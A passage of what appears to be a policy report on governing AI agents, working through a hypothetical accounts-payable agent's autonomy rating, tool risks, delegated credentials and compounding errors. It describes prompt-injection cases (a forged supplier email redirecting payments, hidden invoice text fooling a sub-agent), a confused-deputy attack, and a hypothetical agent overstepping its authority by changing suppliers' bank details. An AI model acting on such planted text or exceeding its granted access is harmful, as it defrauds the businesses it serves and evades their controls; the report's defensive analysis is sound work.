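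Trade associations, including the Consumer Technology Association, BSA and TechNet, asked for guidance that is voluntary, based on risk and not prescriptive. In support, the Consumer Technology Association cited a forecast that agents would bring in $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030. The forecast is a reason to avoid needless obstacles, but it doesn't help identify them. Better arguments for light guidance are that agents vary widely and that the technology may change before NIST can revise a detailed rule. For example, a rule that makes sense for an agent with access to a bank account would be excessive for one that sorts photographs.

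That is a good argument against uniform rules, but it gives NIST little reason to avoid precise wording. NIST could keep a profile entirely voluntary and still specify that an agent able to send money should have a payment limit the model cannot change.

ACT, an association of app developers, worried instead that guidance might assume the resources of the largest technology companies and shut out small developers. This is plausible given the Berkeley profile, which recommends three tiers of oversight: automated monitoring for routine actions, human reviewers for unusual or high-stakes ones, and senior committees for the most critical. A bank could staff all three, but a company of ten people may have to give the reviewer's and the committee's roles to the same person.

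Wallsten and Oh Lam take seriously the worry that large firms will capture the process, but they don't think this is about to happen. The filers work at many different layers of the industry, from models to identity services to cloud platforms, and no single layer is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. They are more concerned about what happens after NIST chooses a technical design. Several companies are promoting their own systems for agent identity, and if NIST adopts one, everyone else will have to design their products to work with it.

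They also doubt that voluntary guidance will stay voluntary. They think courts are likely to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and that government buyers and insurers are likely to require it. They present this as a general expectation and cite no cases. If they are right, small developers would in practice have to meet a standard that larger companies had more staff to help write.

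Matching the burden to what the agent can do would be better than exempting small companies, because a ten-person firm can sell an agent that empties a customer's account as easily as a large firm can. A small firm could then avoid most of the burden by selling an agent that drafts payments and leaves a person to send them.

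## Rating an agent by its autonomy and its tools

To match controls to what an agent can do, an organization needs a way to rate it. The Berkeley profile and the CSA profile both begin with a rating, because it determines how much oversight, testing and logging an agent gets. A wrong rating can lead to the wrong controls. If the manufacturer rates its accounts-payable agent as a drafting aid, its staff can carry out every control for a drafting aid perfectly and still have no way to stop a bad payment.

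### Levels of autonomy

The Berkeley profile's six autonomy levels run from L0 to L5. According to PPC Land, a person directly controls an L0 system, which has no autonomy, while the user of an L5 system only observes.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang name each of the five levels of their scale after the user's role, and their top level is also "Observer". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) summarises that scale and builds on it. Berkeley's middle levels are probably similar to Feng's, so the table uses Feng's roles for L1 to L4. The invoice examples are illustrations.

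| Level | The person's role | The accounts-payable agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Controls the system directly | An employee enters every payment and the software records it |
| L1 | Operator, who directs each action | The agent looks up an order when an employee tells it to |
| L2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | An employee and the agent split a batch of invoices |
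| L3 | Consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences | The agent works through the batch and asks which early-payment discounts to take |
| L4 | Approver, whom the agent asks only in specified risky cases | The agent asks before paying more than $10,000 |
| L5 | Observer, who can only monitor | The agent pays everything overnight and the manager reads the log |

According to PPC Land, agents at L4 and L5 also need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles. The manufacturer's agent is at L5, so it needs all three.

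The Cloud Security Alliance uses four tiers, which also determine how strict an agent's controls should be. A company that uses both profiles has to group some of Berkeley's six levels together. If it puts L3 and L4 in the same tier, it must either give L3 agents the emergency shutdown that Berkeley recommends from L4 upwards, or leave it off L4 agents. The numbers are also easy to confuse in a contract, because L4 is Berkeley's second-highest level, while the fourth tier is the Alliance's highest. A buyer should treat the number as shorthand and ask the vendor to describe what the agent does without approval.

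Whichever scale a company uses, autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. An agent that sorts holiday photographs overnight is at L5, and so is the one that pays suppliers. An L3 agent that asks about discounts but never about amounts could empty the company's account without asking anyone, yet it falls below the level at which Berkeley's extra duties start. Madkour and colleagues partly allow for this elsewhere in their profile, where, PPC Land reports, they recommend real-time failure detection particularly for agents that can act in many ways and take high-stakes, irreversible actions. Whether that advice applies depends on the agent's tools, which the Alliance covers with an inventory.

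### The tool inventory

For each tool an agent can call, the Alliance's inventory covers the scope of the tool's consequences, whether they can be reversed, the credentials the tool uses, and the risk of combining it with other tools. The table below applies the first three to the accounts-payable agent, with illustrative ratings.

| Tool | Scope of consequences | Reversible? | Credentials | Rating on its own |
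|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | None directly | Nothing to reverse | Read access to one mailbox | Low |
| Look up purchase orders | None directly | Nothing to reverse | Read access to the order database | Low |
| Send an invoice to the sub-agent for comparison | One invoice | Yes, until the money leaves | None beyond the two documents | Medium |
| Edit a supplier's record | Every later payment to that supplier | Yes, if the software keeps the old details | Write access to supplier records | High |
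| Schedule a payment | The company's bank balance | Easily before payment day, rarely afterwards | The finance department's payment account | High |

The credentials column can reveal errors in the other columns. Suppose the purchase-order tool offers the agent only a search function but logs in to the database with an account that can also delete orders. The tool is then read-only only because of its code, and a bug or a careless update could change that. If the account can only read, the low rating is much safer.

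A tool's rating depends on which other tools the agent has. The mailbox tool alters nothing when it reads an email, but it brings in text written by strangers. Together with the tool that edits supplier records, it lets a stranger influence where the company's money goes. The mailbox tool therefore deserves a high rating in this agent, though it might keep its low one in an agent that only summarises emails. According to PPC Land, Berkeley's profile also includes the principle that an agent's risk is not simply the sum of its functions, because combined capabilities can create new and more severe threats.

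The number of tool combinations to check grows quickly. Five tools make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, not counting groups of three or more. A reasonable shortcut is to start with pairs in which one tool brings in outside material and the other moves money, changes records or sends out data.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) rates an agent's capabilities, such as running code or carrying out business transactions, instead of its tools. The team, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, and a Singapore university, argues that rules for each tool would be too detailed and would soon go out of date. They also point out that many different products do the same job, such as searching the web, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read code and change it.

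They are right that one tool can contain several risks. The supplier-record tool changes both postal addresses and bank accounts, and a wrong address is a nuisance, while a wrong account can mean losing a large payment. But the manufacturer can keep the inventory and list each operation separately. It could then stop the agent from changing bank accounts while still letting it change addresses. A general entry for "business transactions" would make that option harder to see.

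### A consequence graph for a forged email

An inventory lists what each tool can do, but not how likely the agent is to reach a harmful result. The Alliance's consequence graph is meant to add that likelihood. Each node is a state of the agent, and each edge is a tool call that moves the agent from one state to another, with a probability and a severity.

Suppose a fraudster sends the manufacturer an email that seems to come from its valve supplier and gives a new bank account. A genuine invoice from that supplier, for $40,000, is due on Friday. With made-up but plausible numbers, the path looks like this:

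1. The agent calls the mailbox tool. There is a 20% chance that it accepts the request as genuine and moves to a state in which it plans to change the account. Nothing has changed yet, so the severity is zero.
2. It calls the supplier-record tool. There is a 50% chance that the finance software's own checks let the change through. The record now contains the fraudster's account, and correcting it would take $500 of staff time.
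3. It calls the payment tool. There is a 60% chance that the money leaves before anyone notices. The manufacturer loses $40,000, because it still owes the real supplier.

The chance of reaching the changed record is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and the chance of losing the payment is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%. The expected loss from each forged email is therefore 10% of $500 plus 6% of $40,000, or $2,450. At ten such emails a year, the expected annual loss is $24,500.

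The company can use the graph to compare controls. An employee could phone the supplier, on the number already on file, before any change to its bank details. If this catches nine forgeries in ten, the probability on the second edge falls from 50% to 5% and the expected loss falls to $245 per email. Alternatively, the payment software could send no more than $5,000 in total to any recently changed account. This limit reduces the worst severity but not the probabilities, so the expected loss is at most $350. With both controls, it is at most $35. The phone call alone does slightly better than the limit alone, but the limit still works when the employee forgets to call.

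Nobody knows these probabilities, which weakens the estimate. Without new controls, the expected loss per email is $245 if the chance at the first step is 2%, and $6,125 if it is 50%. A figure that uncertain is of little use in a budget. The comparison between controls is more reliable, because a phone call that catches nine forgeries in ten removes 90% of the expected loss in either case.

Multiplying the probabilities along the path can also give the wrong answer. Each probability has to apply to the cases that got through the previous step, which are not typical cases. Suppose half of forged emails are crude and half are skilful. The crude ones fool the agent 2% of the time and pass the finance software's checks 10% of the time, while the skilful ones do so 38% and 90% of the time. The averages are still 20% and 50%. But most of the emails that fool the agent are now skilful ones, which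 usually pass the software's checks too, so about 17% of forgeries reach the supplier's record instead of 10%. The expected loss rises to roughly $4,200. A company would miss this if it tested each step separately with a fresh set of emails, so it should send the same test emails through the whole path.

The full graph of possible tool calls is too large to draw. An agent that makes ten calls, choosing each time from five tools, has almost ten million possible sequences. The practical approach is to start with the worst outcomes, such as money sent to a stranger, and work backwards to the calls that could lead there. This will miss any harm that nobody thought of, but a partial graph is still better than a list of tools with no connections between them.

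Expected loss is also the same for a certain loss of $2,450 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2.45 million. A small manufacturer could absorb a $2,450 loss every month, but a $2.45 million loss might bankrupt it. The manufacturer should therefore set a maximum loss for any path, whatever its estimated probability.

### Singapore's framework, TrustX and the US bank regulator

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework uses a different method to turn such judgements into a rating. A company identifies its agent's capabilities, looks up the associated risks in a register, and scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It then drops the risks that score below thresholds it sets for itself. The remaining risks need controls, which come in three levels: fundamental controls that a company must adopt, standard ones that it can adapt, and best practices for high-risk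 systems.

Khoo and colleagues work through two imaginary agents. A research agent that searches the web and writes reports starts with 38 applicable risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and these require 17 controls. An agent that builds web apps for non-programmers starts with 48 risks, of which 25 remain. Part of that difference comes from the second company's lower likelihood threshold of 3, so the two totals don't directly measure how much riskier the second agent is.

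The scheme is quick to use, but separate thresholds for impact and likelihood can lead a company to ignore rare but disastrous risks. Suppose the accounts-payable agent could send a whole month's payments to one account, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2. The company would drop that risk under either set of thresholds. Expected loss handles such a case better because a high enough severity can offset a low probability. Khoo and colleagues also recognise that risks from combining capabilities may remain after a company has applied its controls.

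TrustX, from the Responsible AI Institute, treats high scores more cautiously. (Like the Singapore framework, it is abbreviated as ARC.) Liu and colleagues score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reversibility, memory, data sensitivity and control over other agents. A single 3, or an autonomy level of L5, puts the agent in the top tier. A group of agents gets the tier of its riskiest member. Controls in the lowest tier include documentation and audit logs. The middle tier adds controls such as a kill switch, and the top tier can involve third-party validation and board approval.

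The rule about a single high score makes sense for payments. Having no memory and using only one internal system should not offset an agent's ability to send money irreversibly. The scheme also uses an average score to separate the low and middle tiers, but by its own rules the average has no effect. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension averages 1, and a 2 on any dimension already puts it in the middle tier.

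Scoring is a bigger problem than the formula. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, yet they give their sample transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". They also score it as fully reversible, and it ends up in the middle tier. Under the same rubric, the manufacturer's agent scores a 3, for "full transaction execution authority", and goes straight to the top tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores are subjective and call their examples illustrative, but even they, as the scheme's designers, put a typical payments agent a tier too low. A company that wants to avoid extra work could easily do the same.

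The third scheme comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks. Its November 2026 framework helps examiners review banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic systems, and includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system and how much human oversight remains. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists more factors, including reversibility, data sensitivity, the scope of permissions and dependence on other systems.

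Berkeley's approach starts with the agent's autonomy level and adds duties to match. The OCC instead suggests that uses with higher consequences "may warrant greater restrictions on autonomy", so a bank can work out what might go wrong before deciding how much autonomy to allow. The manufacturer would benefit from doing the same. It chooses how much autonomy the agent has, and moving the agent from L5 to L4 for bank changes may achieve more than adding another set of logs.

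The framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Still, Morrison Foerster notes that it gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. Banks that know this will probably prepare for questions on those points.

### Agents whose scope changes

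All these ratings describe an agent at one moment. *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a Stanford Law School commentary on the Berkeley profile, argues that this is a mistake because agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified at deployment. The commentary notes that the profile acknowledges this under Map 3.3, which describes agents' scopes as expanding and contracting with their objectives. Yet according to the commentary, the profile's autonomy levels, role-based permissions and least privilege all assume that a company can define the scope in advance.

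The objection is strongest for agents that can acquire new abilities. If the accounts-payable agent can install a plugin or request wider access to the finance system, last month's inventory may no longer describe it. The objection is weaker for an agent with a fixed set of tools, which can change its plan but cannot issue refunds if the scaffolding offers no refund tool and its account has no permission to make them.

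Stanford Law School's commentary proposes two remedies from its author's catalogue of 48 controls. One is a filter that allows only approved actions. The other is a dry run that compares the agent's planned actions with what the company has approved and blocks any action that doesn't match. Both are sensible, but both still depend on limits set in advance, because someone has to write the list of approved actions. They enforce those limits at every action, much as ordinary access controls check each request as it arrives, and this is a good way to handle an agent whose plans keep changing.

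A check on each action can still miss a harmful combination. The agent is allowed to edit supplier records and schedule payments, so a simple filter would pass both steps of the fraud. The filter also has to check earlier actions, for example by blocking large payments to any account that changed in the past thirty days. The company can use the consequence graph to find the sequences that need such rules.

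The Alliance also proposes periodic recalibration, in which a company updates an agent's tier based on the record of what the agent has done. If the company expected the accounts-payable agent to change bank details a few times a year, but telemetry shows that it now does so every day, the original rating rested on a wrong assumption and the tier should probably go up.

A clean record is much weaker evidence for lowering a tier than a serious near miss is for raising one. Suppose the agent has processed 12,000 invoices in a year without a fraudulent payment. How much this shows depends on how many forged emails the agent faced. If it faced twenty and rejected them all, the true chance of a forgery succeeding could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Future forgers may also be better than past ones. The company should therefore raise the tier after one serious near miss, but require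 a great deal of evidence, including deliberate tests, before lowering it.

Fixed review dates leave gaps too. If a software update adds a refund tool the day after a quarterly review, the old rating stands for three months. Liu and colleagues, who concede that their scores are a "static snapshot", tell users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC framework similarly suggests assessing agents before deployment and after material changes. Both approaches depend on someone noticing the change. It would be safer for the scaffolding to block any tool that isn't in the inventory until someone has rated it.

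## The authority an agent acts under and passes on

An agent's rating sets out how much freedom it should have, but its credentials determine what it can do. A credential is anything a program presents to show that it may use a service, such as a password, a key or a token. The manufacturer's finance software will make a payment if the accounts-payable agent presents a credential belonging to someone who may send money, whatever tier the agent is rated at.

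### How authority reaches the payment tool

Suppose the finance manager hands the agent the month's invoices. Authority then passes along a delegation chain:

1. The manager sets the task, which is to pay every valid invoice. The company has given the manager permission to pay suppliers, edit their records and view the payroll.
2. The agent receives credentials. These could be the manager's own password, the login for a shared account, or a token for this task alone.
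3. The agent calls a tool. The scaffolding attaches the credential to the request, and the finance software looks up what the credential allows.
4. The agent passes an invoice to the comparison sub-agent, with some form of access to the matching order.
5. The sub-agent reports back, and the agent schedules the payment with the credential from step 2.

The task gets narrower as it moves down the chain, but the permissions stay the same unless someone narrows them. If the agent has the manager's password, it can open the payroll even though the manager never mentioned it, because the finance software never receives the wording of the task, which affects only the model's output.

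### Borrowed and excess access

The quickest way to complete step 2 is for the manager to share a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, describes this practice as having quickly become common. The log then records every payment as the manager's, so nobody can tell whether a person or a program sent it. Running the agent under the manager's user account on the manager's laptop causes the same problem.

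A service account belongs to software instead of a person, so using one keeps the manager's name out of the log, but it may carry far more access than the job needs. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement assistant that a team connects to an existing service account to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant, with no attacker involved, has approved items outside company policy and renewed contracts at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically.

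The sub-agent can end up with too much access in a similar way. It only needs to read one invoice and one order, but the simplest code gives it the main agent's token, which also works for payments. Text hidden in an invoice could then lead the sub-agent to send money, although its only job is to compare totals.

Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom cover such cases in joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. It also warns about permissions that software checks only at start-up. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component inside a customer-support agent. The agent still uses its old permissions to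 reach sensitive account functions, and the attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Prompt injection as misuse of authority

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone with less access manipulates into using its access on their behalf. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to any part of the file system. When an insider who isn't in the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both.

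An overlap rule would prevent the second action. Under this rule, the agent may do only what both it and the person making the request have permission to do. The insider has no permission to delete firewall logs, so the deletion would fail even though the agent's own account allows it.

The rule does not protect against prompt injection. For example, the forged email from the supposed valve supplier gives a new bank account. Both the finance manager who set the task and the agent may change bank details, so the rule allows the change. The fraudster has no identity in the system because the finance software treats the email as something the agent read, not as a request from anyone. Every check passes, and the log records the change as the agent's work for the manager. The agencies describe the same problem in a procurement scenario, where an attacker approves payments through a trusted agent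 and legitimate-looking logs delay detection.

One possible remedy is to track where an agent's information came from. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) include this among five areas to explore. With such tracking, a company could block sensitive actions in any task where the agent has read text from outside. This would suit an agent that rarely reads strangers' messages. But the accounts-payable agent reads suppliers' emails in almost every task, so the rule would block nearly all its changes to bank details, and the manufacturer might as well remove that permission.

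### Narrow credentials that expire

The first control is to give each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a cryptographic identity, with separate keys or certificates for every agent. NIST also wants the agent's credentials tied to the user or system that operates it. The log could then show that the invoice agent made a payment on the finance manager's behalf.

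Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a service issue a token that grants limited access without revealing a password. A token for the accounts-payable agent could let it schedule payments of up to $50,000, only to accounts on file, for the next 15 minutes. To pass work to the sub-agent, the agent requests a second, narrower token from the issuing service.

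Permissions should never grow along the chain. If P₀ is the set of things the manager may do, P₁ the agent's set and P₂ the sub-agent's, the rule is P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. However many sub-agents there are, none can do anything the manager couldn't. The issuing service has to enforce this, since an agent that sets its own limits can also raise them. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying the limits from one hop to the next.

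The rule also permits the three sets to be equal, so a company that passes the manager's full access to every sub-agent technically complies. Someone still has to decide what each hop needs, and Booth and colleagues ask how to do that when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. This is fairly easy for the accounts-payable agent, because its work is narrow and repetitive. It is much harder for a general office assistant that might book a flight one hour and edit a contract the next. The agencies suggest just-in-time credentials, which a service issues only when the agent needs to do something high-impact. That helps if a person or a fixed rule decides whether the need is real. If the service accepts whatever reason the model gives, an attacker can use a forged email to get the model to request credentials, and the service will issue them.

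Short lifetimes mainly limit the damage from theft. Developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs, and anyone who finds an ordinary key can use it. A stolen key may work for a year, while a 15-minute token soon becomes useless. Another technique, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes the sender prove that it also has a private key, so a stolen token alone is not enough. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. None of this helps with the forged email, because the agent acts on it within minutes, using a valid token.

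The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry proposal, would go further and tie each short-lived identity to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Services would check this evidence before every critical operation. The check should catch an agent that someone has tampered with, but not one misled by an email it has read, since its code and model would be unchanged.

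Expiry also limits how long a company waits to cut an agent off. If the agent gets through a thousand invoices in eight hours, it schedules about 125 payments an hour. Suppose an employee spots a fault and revokes the agent's access just after it gets a new token. The agent schedules about 31 more payments if the payment software accepts the token until it expires, but none after the one under way if the software checks for revoked credentials on every call. Part of the chain will keep running unless the company also revokes the sub-agents' tokens.

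Narrow credentials also won't limit an agent that can find broader ones. NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may come across forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The manufacturer should therefore search its shared folders and old scripts for passwords before the agent starts work.

### A register with a named person

The agencies recommend a trusted register of agents that links each identity to its authorised role. The company should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and its systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. This makes the register much stronger than an ordinary inventory under Govern 1.6, which doesn't stop an unlisted agent from connecting.

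Each entry should also name an accountable person. Bradshaw's procurement assistant had no named sponsor, so nobody in particular had the job of asking why it could change bank details. The manufacturer's entry might contain:

- the finance manager as the accountable person, and a deputy
- the staff who may give the agent tasks
- the permissions it holds and the date they expire
- the one sub-agent it may use, and what it may pass to that sub-agent

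When the finance manager leaves, the company should suspend the agent's credentials until someone else takes over the entry.

The last item also lets the company compare actual delegation with the plan. A thousand invoices should produce a thousand hand-offs, each with read access to two documents. If the log shows a sub-agent starting another sub-agent, or thirty hand-offs that included the payment tool, something has changed since the company approved the design. This comparison is good at finding careless updates and gradual growth in access, but it won't catch a forged email if the agent acts on it using only approved hand-offs. The agencies want operators to record the whole chain of grants, put an expiry time on each delegation and keep agents from writing to the logs.

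A company's register also covers only its own agents, so the supplier's invoicing agent won't be in it. The NCCoE project initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The US government has a similar problem internally. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that the government has no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies.

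### Removing one permission

With these controls in place, the manufacturer's chain might look like this. The limits are illustrative.

| Permission | Finance manager | Main agent | Comparison sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read purchase orders | All | All | Only the order it is comparing |
| Change a supplier's postal address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Yes | Yes | No |
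| Schedule a payment | Up to $100,000 | Up to $50,000, to accounts on file | No |
| View the payroll | Yes | No | No |
| Pass access on | To the main agent | Read access to one invoice and one order | No |

The permissions shrink each time they are passed on, but the forged email still works. The agent stays within its limits when it changes the bank account on file to the fraudster's and then schedules the $40,000 payment.

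Suppose the manufacturer removes the agent's permission to change bank accounts. The agent reads the same email, the model treats it as genuine, and the agent calls the supplier-record tool. The finance software rejects the call, so on Friday the $40,000 goes to the real valve supplier. The earlier consequence graph put the expected loss at $2,450 per forged email. On this path it falls to zero, however convincing the email is.

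The payment tool must not let the agent bypass this. If the tool accepts any account number that the model supplies, the agent can pay the fraudster without changing the supplier's record. The tool should accept only a supplier's identification number and look up the account number in the supplier's record.

Removing the agent's access to the mailbox would have stopped the attack too, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing its job. A company should look for a permission that the attack requires but the agent's work rarely does. With a few hundred suppliers, genuine changes of bank account are probably rare enough for an employee to handle. That employee can also fall for a forged email, so the phone call to the number on file is still worth making.

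Other attacks are still possible. A dishonest supplier can bill for valves it never delivered, and the money will go to the correct account. Hidden text in an invoice can cause the sub-agent to falsely report a match. The sub-agent can no longer send money itself, but the main agent may act on its report. Ordinary code that compares the totals would be a better check than a second model, because hidden text can't influence it.

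### Enforcement outside the model

Removing the permission works because the finance software enforces the restriction. The manufacturer could instead have told the model never to change bank details because of an email, but it would then depend on the model following that instruction every time.

Most of the companies and groups that answered NIST's request on agent security considered this too risky. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the filers saw indirect prompt injection as the leading threat and rejected "the model will refuse" as a control. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model, meaning software that applies fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same request. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited attacks that adapt to a defence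 and get past it more than 90% of the time.

Most invoice fraudsters are probably less skilled than the researchers who design such attacks, so 90% may be too pessimistic for the manufacturer. But even if a much better model rejected 99% of forged emails, and each attempt were independent, a fraudster who sent 100 would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of getting at least one through, or about 63%. All 100 would fail if the finance software gave the agent no way to change a bank account.

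A model that usually refuses is still useful because it reduces the number of attacks that reach the fixed rules and may detect a suspicious request that no rule covers. The fixed layer also has a weakness, since it enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones. If someone sets the payment limit at $500,000 by mistake, the software will allow a payment of $499,000.

### What NIST and the cyber agencies advise

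NIST has concentrated on applying existing identity standards to agents. In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed work on identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people who delegate to them, logging their actions, and tracking their data. They eventually aim to produce a practice guide with examples built from commercial products. They also ask many basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

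In a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) put the number of formal responses at over 600. NIST drew on public comments for its August post, where it argues that agents mostly revive old problems in managing access: shared passwords, keys that last too long and permissions that are too broad. Its main principles are that agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, that their tokens should be narrow in scope and short-lived, and that authority should diminish as agents delegate it. NIST promised a follow-up on principles for durable design, and Booth and three colleagues published their post on design tenets on 27 October.

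The approach is sensible for the first two problems in the manufacturer's chain, borrowed access and excess access. Companies have decades of experience with both, though they have often handled them badly. Even for these problems, the technology is less ready than a list of standards suggests. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people and agents expect finer-grained answers than today's identity systems can give, because those systems are still maturing. The approach suits prompt injection less well, because the attacker doesn't need to log in. NIST (2026) took a different approach to prompt injection on 9 November, when it released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

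The identity project is still at an early stage, and NIST has not yet decided whether to build a demonstration. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and NCCoE invites further feedback there.

The six cyber agencies are more cautious. They give detailed advice on credentials, but also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out letting an agent send $50,000. Yet the same document recommends human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them. The agencies also recommend expanding an agent's access in stages, so the two pieces of advice make most sense as a sequence. The manufacturer could begin with an agent that matches invoices and drafts payments, and let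 it send money only after testing its credentials, limits and revocation.

### Permitted mistakes and shared responsibility

Even perfect access control would let some bad payments through. Suppose the manufacturer buys from both Northfield Valves and Northfield Valve Services, and the agent pays a $4,000 invoice to the wrong one. The payment would pass every access check, because the agent has its own identity, its token is valid, the amount is under the limit and the account is on file. A reader who commented on NIST's August post made the general point that permissions "control the reach" of an agent but not what it does within that reach.

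More detailed rules can catch some of these mistakes. The payment software could require the supplier, order number and amount to match a single purchase order, which would stop the Northfield payment. That check would not detect faulty goods or a discount the buyer had agreed by phone, because every such rule depends on someone having recorded the right fact beforehand.

When a bad payment goes through, several parties may have contributed to it. In the case of the forged email, the developer trained a model that followed planted text. The vendor sold a tool that treats a new bank account like a new postal address. The manufacturer, as the deployer, granted the permission, and the finance manager, as the user, started the overnight run without checking the settings. Each can reasonably blame the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem inside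 the system, where several agents each make part of a decision and fragmented logs make the cause hard to find.

The agencies give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators, and want policies to define legal accountability and ownership of risk. A good starting point is to assign each duty to whoever can carry it out, which fits the Berkeley profile's separate advice for developers, vendors, buyers and users. It is easiest for the vendor to put addresses and bank accounts under separate permissions. The manufacturer decides which permissions to grant, and the manager decides which invoices go into the run. The contract with the vendor should record this division and state who bears the loss if a control fails, because the register covers only who is accountable for the agent inside the company.

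Naming an accountable person can also go wrong. If the finance manager's name is in the register but only the IT department can change the agent's permissions, the company has someone to blame for a bad payment but has not made one less likely. The named person should be able to suspend the agent, reduce its access and refuse an update, and should have time to check what it is doing.

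## Errors that compound over many steps

Access controls limit what a mistaken agent can do, but they don't make its mistakes rarer. Even a low error rate can ruin a long task, because an agent may take a hundred steps and one bad step can spoil the result.

### A formula for long tasks

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step therefore completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

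A check that catches and repairs a share c of the errors as they happen lowers the failure rate per step from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), because a step then fails only if the agent makes an error and the check misses it. The table uses c = 0.9.

| Steps the agent gets right | 100-step tasks completed, no check | 100-step tasks completed, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

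A check that repairs nine in ten errors reduces errors as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many. The manufacturer can't retrain the model inside its accounts-payable agent, but it can reduce errors by checking the agent's work.

If each invoice takes ten steps, the right n is ten, because a mistake on one invoice usually doesn't affect the next. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would then get about 96 of a month's thousand invoices wrong without the check and about 10 with it. It is easy to use the month's total of 10,000 steps by mistake, which gives the chance of completing every invoice without an error, and that chance is practically zero.

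A 90% repair rate is probably optimistic for an automatic check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) summarises two experiments. In ToolSafe, checks on individual steps cut harmful tool calls by an average of 65% while the agents were under attack. In WebGuard, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Both experiments concerned harmful actions, which may be easier or harder to spot than a misread order number. If the repair rate c is 0.65, the 99% agent completes about 70% of its 100-step tasks instead of 90%.

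Checks also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it will raise about 200 false alarms over the month along with 90 real ones, and somebody has to sort them.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads one European date will probably misread the next. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones. That is 57% overall, compared with 37% if it had the same 99% accuracy on every task.

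Clustered errors therefore make the formula underestimate the success rate on the average task, but they can also make it overestimate the benefit of the check. A second copy of the same model, used as the checker, may misread the same dates. A check that catches 90% of the errors a tester plants might catch only 30% of the agent's own, which would lower the success rate in the simple formula from 90% to about 50%. A company should measure the catch rate c on errors its agent really made.

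Agents also correct themselves. When a tool returns an error message, the model receives it on the next turn and can try something else. This mostly helps with errors that produce a message, and a wrong account number in the right format doesn't produce one.

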